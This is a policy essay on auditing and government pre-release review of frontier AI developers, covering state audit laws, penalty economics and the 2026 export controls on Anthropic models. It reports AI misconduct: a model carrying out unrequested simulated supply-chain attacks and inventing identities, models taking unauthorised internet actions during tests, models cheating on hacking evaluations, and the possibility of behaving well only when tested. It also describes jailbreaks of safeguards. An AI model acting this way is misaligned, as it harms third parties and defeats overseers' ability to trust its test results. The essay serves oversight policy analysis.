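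An accurate audit can also mislead. Auditors might correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but never see a riskier model that its researchers use internally. Or the company might give the audited model a new tool the following week. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to come with its assumptions and to lapse when any assumption stops being true, which could happen within days.

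### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. According to a National Law Review summary, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted version, and to send them to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

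The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The company in the earlier example, which raised its own virology limit so it could release its model, would therefore probably pass, though Illinois would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

How much an auditor finds will depend on access. With only documents and interviews, an auditor could confirm that the release committee met and approved the model without learning that the committee saw only the favourable results. Yearly audits also leave gaps. If an auditor finishes in January 2028 and the company releases a new model in February, nobody has to check how the company handled that release until 2029.

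### California's registered auditors

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets rules for them, and SB 813, which lets the state give some of them a higher credential.

Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to check whether an AI developer's internal controls meet state law. The digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* lists several safeguards for independence. An auditor may not have a financial interest that could impair its judgement, negotiate for a job with a company during the audit, or retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors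 can't evaluate their own earlier work. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

Under SB 813 the state can designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations. An executive order of 18 September moved the deadline for publishing the criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, does not require developers to hire one of these auditors. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that meets the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may count the audit in the developer's favour. This possibility gives developers a reason to buy audits and to prefer auditors who find few problems.

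The two laws define a covered audit as a check on compliance with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 would also have counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis, but the legislature dropped that provision. A designated verifier could still use its expertise to test whether a model is dangerous, but only if the developer asked it to.

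These laws are supposed to supply the verification in "trust but verify", the approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California in 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies are then meant to verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules. But SB 53 requires no outside check of that evidence, and Carnegie concludes that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models.

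Newsom's expert advisers, who include Hadfield, have since recommended that the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the proposals, published on 18 November, which would also require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. Verifiers would then judge safety by a standard the company did not write. The legislature would still have to pass a law.

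### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. California also lets a verifier accept payment from the developer, at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. This rule stops developers from paying more for a favorable finding, but an auditor that displeases a client may still lose next year's contract.

Financial auditors have the same problem, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients. There are very few frontier AI developers to audit. An auditing firm whose revenue came equally from five of them would lose a fifth of it if one left.

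Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy might pay for audits instead of the developers being audited. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each works. Money shouldn't be an obstacle, since a 0.01% levy on a company with $47 billion in annual revenue would raise $4.7 million a year, roughly the cost of a level 3 audit.

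Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and developers recruit from the same group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write Carnegie's report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions, though long ones would further shrink a field that is already too small.

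### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Visiting auditors can easily miss it when a company repeats a test until it gets a convenient score, or when it uses models internally that it hasn't released. An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they ran, which would make it harder for the company to repeat them this way, and might also see the unreleased models.

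The arrangement resembles the Boeing unit that certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, with the important difference that the evaluators would have another employer. The terms of the arrangement matter more than where the evaluators work. To be useful to an agency, they would need to choose their own questions, see unreleased models and report to officials without the company's approval. Brundage and colleagues' level 3 comes closest to this, and it requires funding from someone other than the developer. With enough access, embedded evaluators could check both whether the company follows its framework and whether the model is safe. But these promises are voluntary, and Anthropic has already withdrawn its earlier promise to pause.

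California may require frontier developers to accept on-site verifiers. Newsom's September order asked experts to study whether the state's designated verifiers could fill that role. If SB 813's payment rule applied to those verifiers, the developers could still be paying them.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can know things that a company hides from its auditors, such as a deleted test result or a manager's order to stop looking. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and lets them sue. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that if an employee proves a violation of this ban, the company has to show that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did. Courts can award legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating.

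California's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An engineer on a product team who saw that a colleague had left a bad result out of the system card might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Illinois also bans retaliation and requires large developers to set up a channel for anonymous reports.

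Whistleblowers cost the state almost nothing, but they bear the risk themselves, and the state can't control when they come forward. They are also better at exposing lies than honest mistakes, since an employee can't report a danger that no one at the company has noticed. Brundage and colleagues would offer rewards at level 4 for revealing hidden computing or theft. An agency considering an exemption could infer little from the absence of complaints unless it knew that employees felt safe making them.

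### What a delay costs and what a fine costs

Suppose a developer finds shortly before release that its model can do something dangerous. If it reports the result, officials will delay the release for 30 days while they review the model. The developer can avoid the delay by leaving the result out. A penalty makes reporting the less expensive choice only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the cost of the delay.

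Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. If 5% of this depends on the new model and the company loses all of that revenue while it waits, a 30-day delay costs about $193 million ($47 billion × 0.05 × 30/365), or $6.4 million a day. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than the company would lose in four hours of delay. Even if the state were certain to catch the company, it would have to prove 193 separate violations before the fines matched the revenue gained by avoiding the delay. In Illinois, where the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation, the state would have to prove about 65.

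The 5% is a guess, but a $1 million fine, even if certain to be imposed, would outweigh the delay only if the share of revenue that depends on the model were below 0.03%. At 1%, the delay costs $39 million, and at 20% it costs $773 million. These estimates probably overstate the loss, because some customers would buy later and the company would save the cost of running the model. But even if nine-tenths of the money arrived eventually, the delay would cost $19 million at the 5% share.

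Larger penalties change the result. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which would be $1.41 billion at Anthropic's revenue rate. Losing exempt status could also be expensive. Suppose a developer that is caught loses its exemption for two years, and that each of the four models like this one it would have released in that time must now wait 30 days. The table shows how likely the developer must be to get caught before honesty costs less than dishonesty.

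| Penalty | Model earns 1% of revenue | Model earns 5% | Model earns 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 fine of $1 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | 3% | 14% | 55% |
| Full review of the next four models | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last row stays at 25% because a more valuable model raises the gain from cheating and the loss from later delays by the same proportion. But losing the exemption is a large penalty only if it covered major releases, so the exemptions that are safest to grant also deter cheating the least. Under the cautious model clause for proven developers, for example, a flagship would get a full review anyway, and a developer that lost its exemption would lose only its faster updates.

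Hadfield's registry would allow a harsher version. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. If a suspension cut Anthropic's revenue in half for 30 days, the company would lose about $1.9 billion, and a 10% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it in the 5% case. A suspension would also hurt the hospitals and businesses that relied on the models, so officials might hesitate to order one, much as the SEC has hesitated to strip large banks of their privileges.

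A developer pays a penalty only if its violation is discovered and the state brings a case and wins. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Audits would help, but how much they deter depends on the size of the fine. Suppose an audit raises the chance of paying from 5% to 30%. With a fine of 3% of turnover, the expected penalty rises from about $70 million to $423 million. With SB 53's fine, it rises from $50,000 to $300,000, which a company of this size would hardly notice.

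Besides fines, a developer whose lie came to light after a disaster could face ruinous lawsuits and lose customers. California's suit against OpenAI seeks court-ordered changes that could cost far more than $1 million. These risks probably do more than SB 53's penalties to keep developers honest. But they deter a company least when it expects nothing to go wrong, as it presumably does when it releases a model despite a bad result.

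Heavy penalties for hiding a test result give developers another reason not to run the test, so the penalty for skipping it would have to be about as severe.

### What an agency would need to verify

Before an agency could excuse a model from review on the strength of the developer's reports, someone independent would have to confirm:

- that the developer reported every run of the required tests, including the bad ones
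- that the model it tested, with the same tools and safeguards, is the one the public will get
- that outsiders get similar results when they repeat some of the tests, including on a version trained not to refuse
- that the company isn't using a more dangerous model internally that nobody outside has examined
- that the developer's limits are strict enough by a standard it did not write

A level 2 audit could cover most of the first three points but only part of the fourth, because auditors at that level can't detect a system the company deliberately hides. The last point needs an official standard of the kind California's advisers have proposed.

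A level 2 audit also takes months, while the reviews under discussion take about 30 days, so a developer that needed a new audit for each model would wait longer for its exemption than for the review. Auditors could do the company-wide work in advance, as the FDA hoped to do with software makers, and then examine only what was new. But a pre-deployment review consists mostly of testing what is new about a model.

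Until level 3 and 4 audits become feasible, an auditor can't rule out that a determined company is deceiving it. An auditor also can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for a level 1 audit is that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", but a more skilled team with more time might have found some. Even a level 3 auditor, with full access to the model and years to study it, could miss a weakness that the whole industry's safety methods share, including one that lets a model behave well only during testing.

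## What government review adds and what it costs

An auditor mostly checks what a company has done, while a government evaluator tests the model itself. Exempting a developer from review loses something valuable only if those tests find dangers the developer missed. Some evidence on this now comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American institute that became CAISI. According to AISI's blog, they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and both have tested other models since.

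### What the testers found

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI found in it. An attacker could have used them to take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's testers at first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless. They then added a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

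This case shows that government testers can find flaws that a capable developer misses. It is weaker evidence for requiring developers to wait for review before release, because CAISI found the flaws by attacking a product that was already on sale, although it had studied an earlier version.

From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while the company was still building them, and the two teams met roughly every week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining parts of its monitoring system. By the end, AISI could still bypass all the safeguards at once, but only with sophisticated methods that set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

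The testers had help from OpenAI that no criminal would get. The company gave them access to unreleased prototypes, to versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and to the private reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also stopped banning their accounts. Some of the weaknesses would therefore have been much harder for an outsider to find. But with this access, a small team found in weeks what attackers might have taken far longer to discover.

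Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both government bodies tested the filters that block dangerous requests to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. One was a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of fixing only that flaw.

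Both accounts come from the companies, which could choose what to disclose. Neither includes the number of tests that found nothing or an example of a finding that stopped a release. The accounts show that government testers improved the safeguards, but not how often a review would prevent a disaster.

### Comparing the findings with the developer's claims

Government evaluators can also run the same tests on rival companies' models before release. AISI has a set of 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average success rates on the expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. These results were broadly consistent with Anthropic's warning that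 Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and showed that a competitor had caught up within weeks. But the network was simulated, and ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate.

The clearest disagreement concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026. OpenAI claimed in its system card that Astra stayed within users' limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

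AISI published a very different result on 28 September. It had tested whether the models would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The targets were simulated and the evaluators had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, so customers wouldn't see attacks at anything like this rate.

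The companies' and governments' figures can both be right, because the tests covered different situations. Astra is also better at hacking than Sol, so it may have finished more of the attacks it began. Even so, someone who read only OpenAI's launch announcement would have thought the new model was safer in the same respect that AISI found it more dangerous. Socket says the system card described independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and invented fake identities, findings the announcement left out. The card could include these findings only because outsiders had tested the model.

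### When a government test goes wrong

Government testers can lose control of a model too. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran two hacking challenges using models with live internet access. Its technical paper, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, reports 122 attempts and 19 instances of unauthorised action on the internet, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

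AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. By then it had been going on for up to three days. In its incident report, AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour and calls the extent and severity unexpected. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, Anthropic replied that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions" unlike those of Anthropic's products.

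That reply fairly describes the products, but testers often have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. Reviewing every frontier model would require many more of these tests, each with secure equipment and people watching it. AISI also found models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations, so a government score can mislead just as a developer's can.

### What CAISI has to work with

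CAISI depends heavily on the companies it tests. It has no general power to demand a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements for access. SEN-X's *Daily AI News* (2026) notes that CAISI announced three of these on 5 May 2026. Companies also lend it resources. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the government dedicated staff, computing power for tests, and early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6.

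This help speeds up reviews because developers know their models best, but it carries the same risk as the FAA's dependence on Boeing. OpenAI has asked Congress to give CAISI more money and let it hire faster, which suggests that the agency is short of money and staff.

Reviewers would cost much less than the delays might. If CAISI got the $100 million a year implied by the early draft of the FRONTIER Act and spent all of it on twenty reviews, each would cost $5 million.

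Developers might also cooperate less with a compulsory review than with voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers private documents and unfinished safeguards partly because they wanted help, and a company facing a possible veto might hand over only what the law required. OpenAI says that ongoing work with evaluators can achieve more than a single test before release. This supports starting reviews early, but an agency that relies only on goodwill can't test a company that refuses.

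### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defending computer networks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

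Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

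That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Reports disagree about the government's reasons. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Dario Amodei had refused to fix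 the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It said no company could release a frontier model if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because export rules had not been designed for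 models that people use over the internet.

The government eased the controls on 26 June by letting approved organisations use Mythos 5. Lutnick noted in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

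According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had also found that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

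If Anthropic is right, the public lost a useful model for more than two weeks, and the only benefit was a slightly better filter. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Axios reported that the loss of the models had weakened allied countries' cyber defences. If officials were right about Chinese access, the benefit may have been larger, but they have published too little for outsiders to judge.

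The episode also shows a limit of pre-deployment review, since the government's testers had already examined Fable and either missed Amazon's technique or thought it unimportant. A review with written findings would have required them to say which kinds of jailbreak were acceptable. Anthropic and the government could then have judged Amazon's discovery by an agreed standard, instead of having to argue about it in 90 minutes without one.

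### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government eased its restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked for the limit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said officials had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but did not want this kind of review to become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

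CAISI ran more tests, and officials met with OpenAI again. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly two days later. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

The staged release took 13 days, less than half of the 30 days in the June order, and some customers could use the model in the meantime. This was much milder than switching off a product. But Axios did not describe any danger that the extra testing found. The delay may have been worthwhile if CAISI found something serious, but if it found nothing, OpenAI's customers waited for reassurance that the public never saw.

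### How much disclosure counted

Fable came off the market even though Anthropic had a published safety framework, detailed system cards and a history of giving its models to government testers. That record may even have attracted attention, since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos first led the White House to act on frontier models.

Anthropic's relations with officials seem to have mattered more. The company had already quarrelled with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan also describe a dispute over who could use Mythos. Officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, and the company later added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. An official could reasonably worry about that, but a system card wouldn't settle the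 matter.

On 1 September, Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic" because it had "done what we asked", according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post citing Axios. Two days later, a Pentagon official said the company was still a supply-chain risk. The two departments differed because they were judging different things, not because Anthropic's framework had become more or less trustworthy in between. Neither was mainly judging whether the company's next model would be safe.

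This case involves only one company, in a dispute with an administration that disliked it, so it can't show that officials always ignore disclosure. Disclosure also helped officials learn about Mythos's abilities early enough to protect important networks. But the events of 2026 give developers little reason to expect that a good framework will earn them lighter treatment.

### Secrecy and political favour

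The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed similar ones. It objects to a president deciding in secret, without clear authority from Congress, who may release or use a frontier model. It gives the example of an administration that accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested release its own. Both cases are hypothetical, but under secret rules the public might never learn about a real one.

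People on the right have made similar complaints. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than formal licensing, because companies can hardly dispute a decision that officially doesn't exist. The James Madison Institute warns that a condition about cyber weapons could over time become a condition about a model's political output. In Britain, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the American approach as volatile.

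The Center for American Progress would keep government involved by letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, with required disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision.

Some supporters of exemption see it as another protection. If the law listed the conditions and a developer met them, officials couldn't hold up its model because they disliked its chief executive. How well this works depends on the conditions. An official can't easily deny that a company has had three models reviewed in 36 months. But if the law exempts developers with a "responsible safety culture", the officials who used to decide whether a model could be released would instead decide which developers qualify. An administration could then reward its friends by exempting them while their competitors waited 30 days.

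If secrecy is the problem, publishing the review's standards and results solves more of it than letting some companies avoid the review.

An exemption would also do little if officials kept other ways to stop a release. If the cautious model clause for proven developers had been law in June, Fable 5 would probably still have needed a full review, because it was more capable than Anthropic's previous releases. Even if it had been exempt, Lutnick could still have used export controls. To protect a developer from that, Congress would have to limit the government's other powers, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do.

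### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost if the chance that it averts a harm the developer would have missed, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds the cost of the delay. By the earlier estimate, a 30-day delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size $193 million in revenue. The break-even chance is therefore about 19% (193 ÷ 1,000) for a harm of $1 billion and about 0.19% for a harm of $100 billion.

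The table gives the break-even chance for other delay costs. The $19 million row applies if nine-tenths of the lost revenue arrives later. The $64 million row is for a ten-day review with the same daily loss as the full review, and the last row applies if society loses three times as much as the company.

| Cost of the delay | $1 billion harm | $10 billion harm | $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
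| $19 million | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.019% |
| $64 million | 6.4% | 0.64% | 0.064% |
| $193 million | 19% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| $579 million | 58% | 5.8% | 0.58% |

Nobody knows the real chance that reviewing a given model would avert a disaster, but it helps to break that chance into parts. In the invented figures from the case for proven developers, an established company misses something serious in 2% of its models, and reviewers catch half of what it misses. Most missed dangers won't lead to a disaster, so suppose that one in ten would. The chance that the review averts a disaster is then 0.1% (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1). If the possible harm is $100 billion, the review is worth $100 million. That is less than the $193 million cost of the longer delay but more than the $64 million cost of the shorter one, provided the shorter review catches as much.

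For a newcomer that misses something in 10% of its models, the same review is worth $500 million and easily pays for itself. So a record that showed this difference could justify lighter treatment, if the potential harm were the same. The government testers' published work doesn't include these figures. To estimate them, an agency would need to record how often its reviews found serious problems in each developer's models, counting the reviews that found none.

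### Why lost revenue is the wrong cost

A developer loses revenue while its model is under review, but much of that revenue goes to someone else. Suppose a business would pay $100 a month for a new model that does work worth $150 to it. During the review, the business instead pays $100 a month for a rival's model that does work worth $130. Each month, the first developer loses $100 of revenue and its rival gains $100. If the two models cost about the same to run, society loses only the $20 difference in the value of the work. If the business instead keeps using the developer's older model at the same price, and that model also does work worth $130, the business loses $20 a month and the developer loses nothing.

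A developer's lost revenue can also understate the harm of delaying a release. A hospital might use a new model to repair flaws in its network before criminals found them, and the damage it avoided could be worth far more than its subscription. If review delays the model by a month, the hospital stays exposed for that month, while the developer loses only the subscription fee. Delaying medical research could do similar harm. A staged release reduces this harm by letting defenders use the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

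Critics also worry that delays will help foreign competitors. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that stops the technology's development will leave the United States behind. AISI's measurements suggest that US developers could wait a month and keep most of their lead, at least in hacking. In July 2026 it found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The loss wouldn't grow with each release unless the reviews also slowed work on the next model.

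The same gap limits what a review can achieve. If officials block a model because of its hacking ability, an open model may match that ability within months, so the block would mainly give defenders time to repair their systems.

A 30-day review can delay a release by much less than 30 days if it starts before the model is finished. AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards while the company was still developing them. If a developer submits a nearly finished model a month before its planned release, the release might wait only a few days while reviewers check later changes. At $6.4 million a day, a five-day wait would cost the company $32 million, and the break-even chance for a $100 billion harm would fall to about 0.03%. A developer that found problems late or changed the model heavily at the last minute would wait longer, but a second set of tests is also most useful in those cases.
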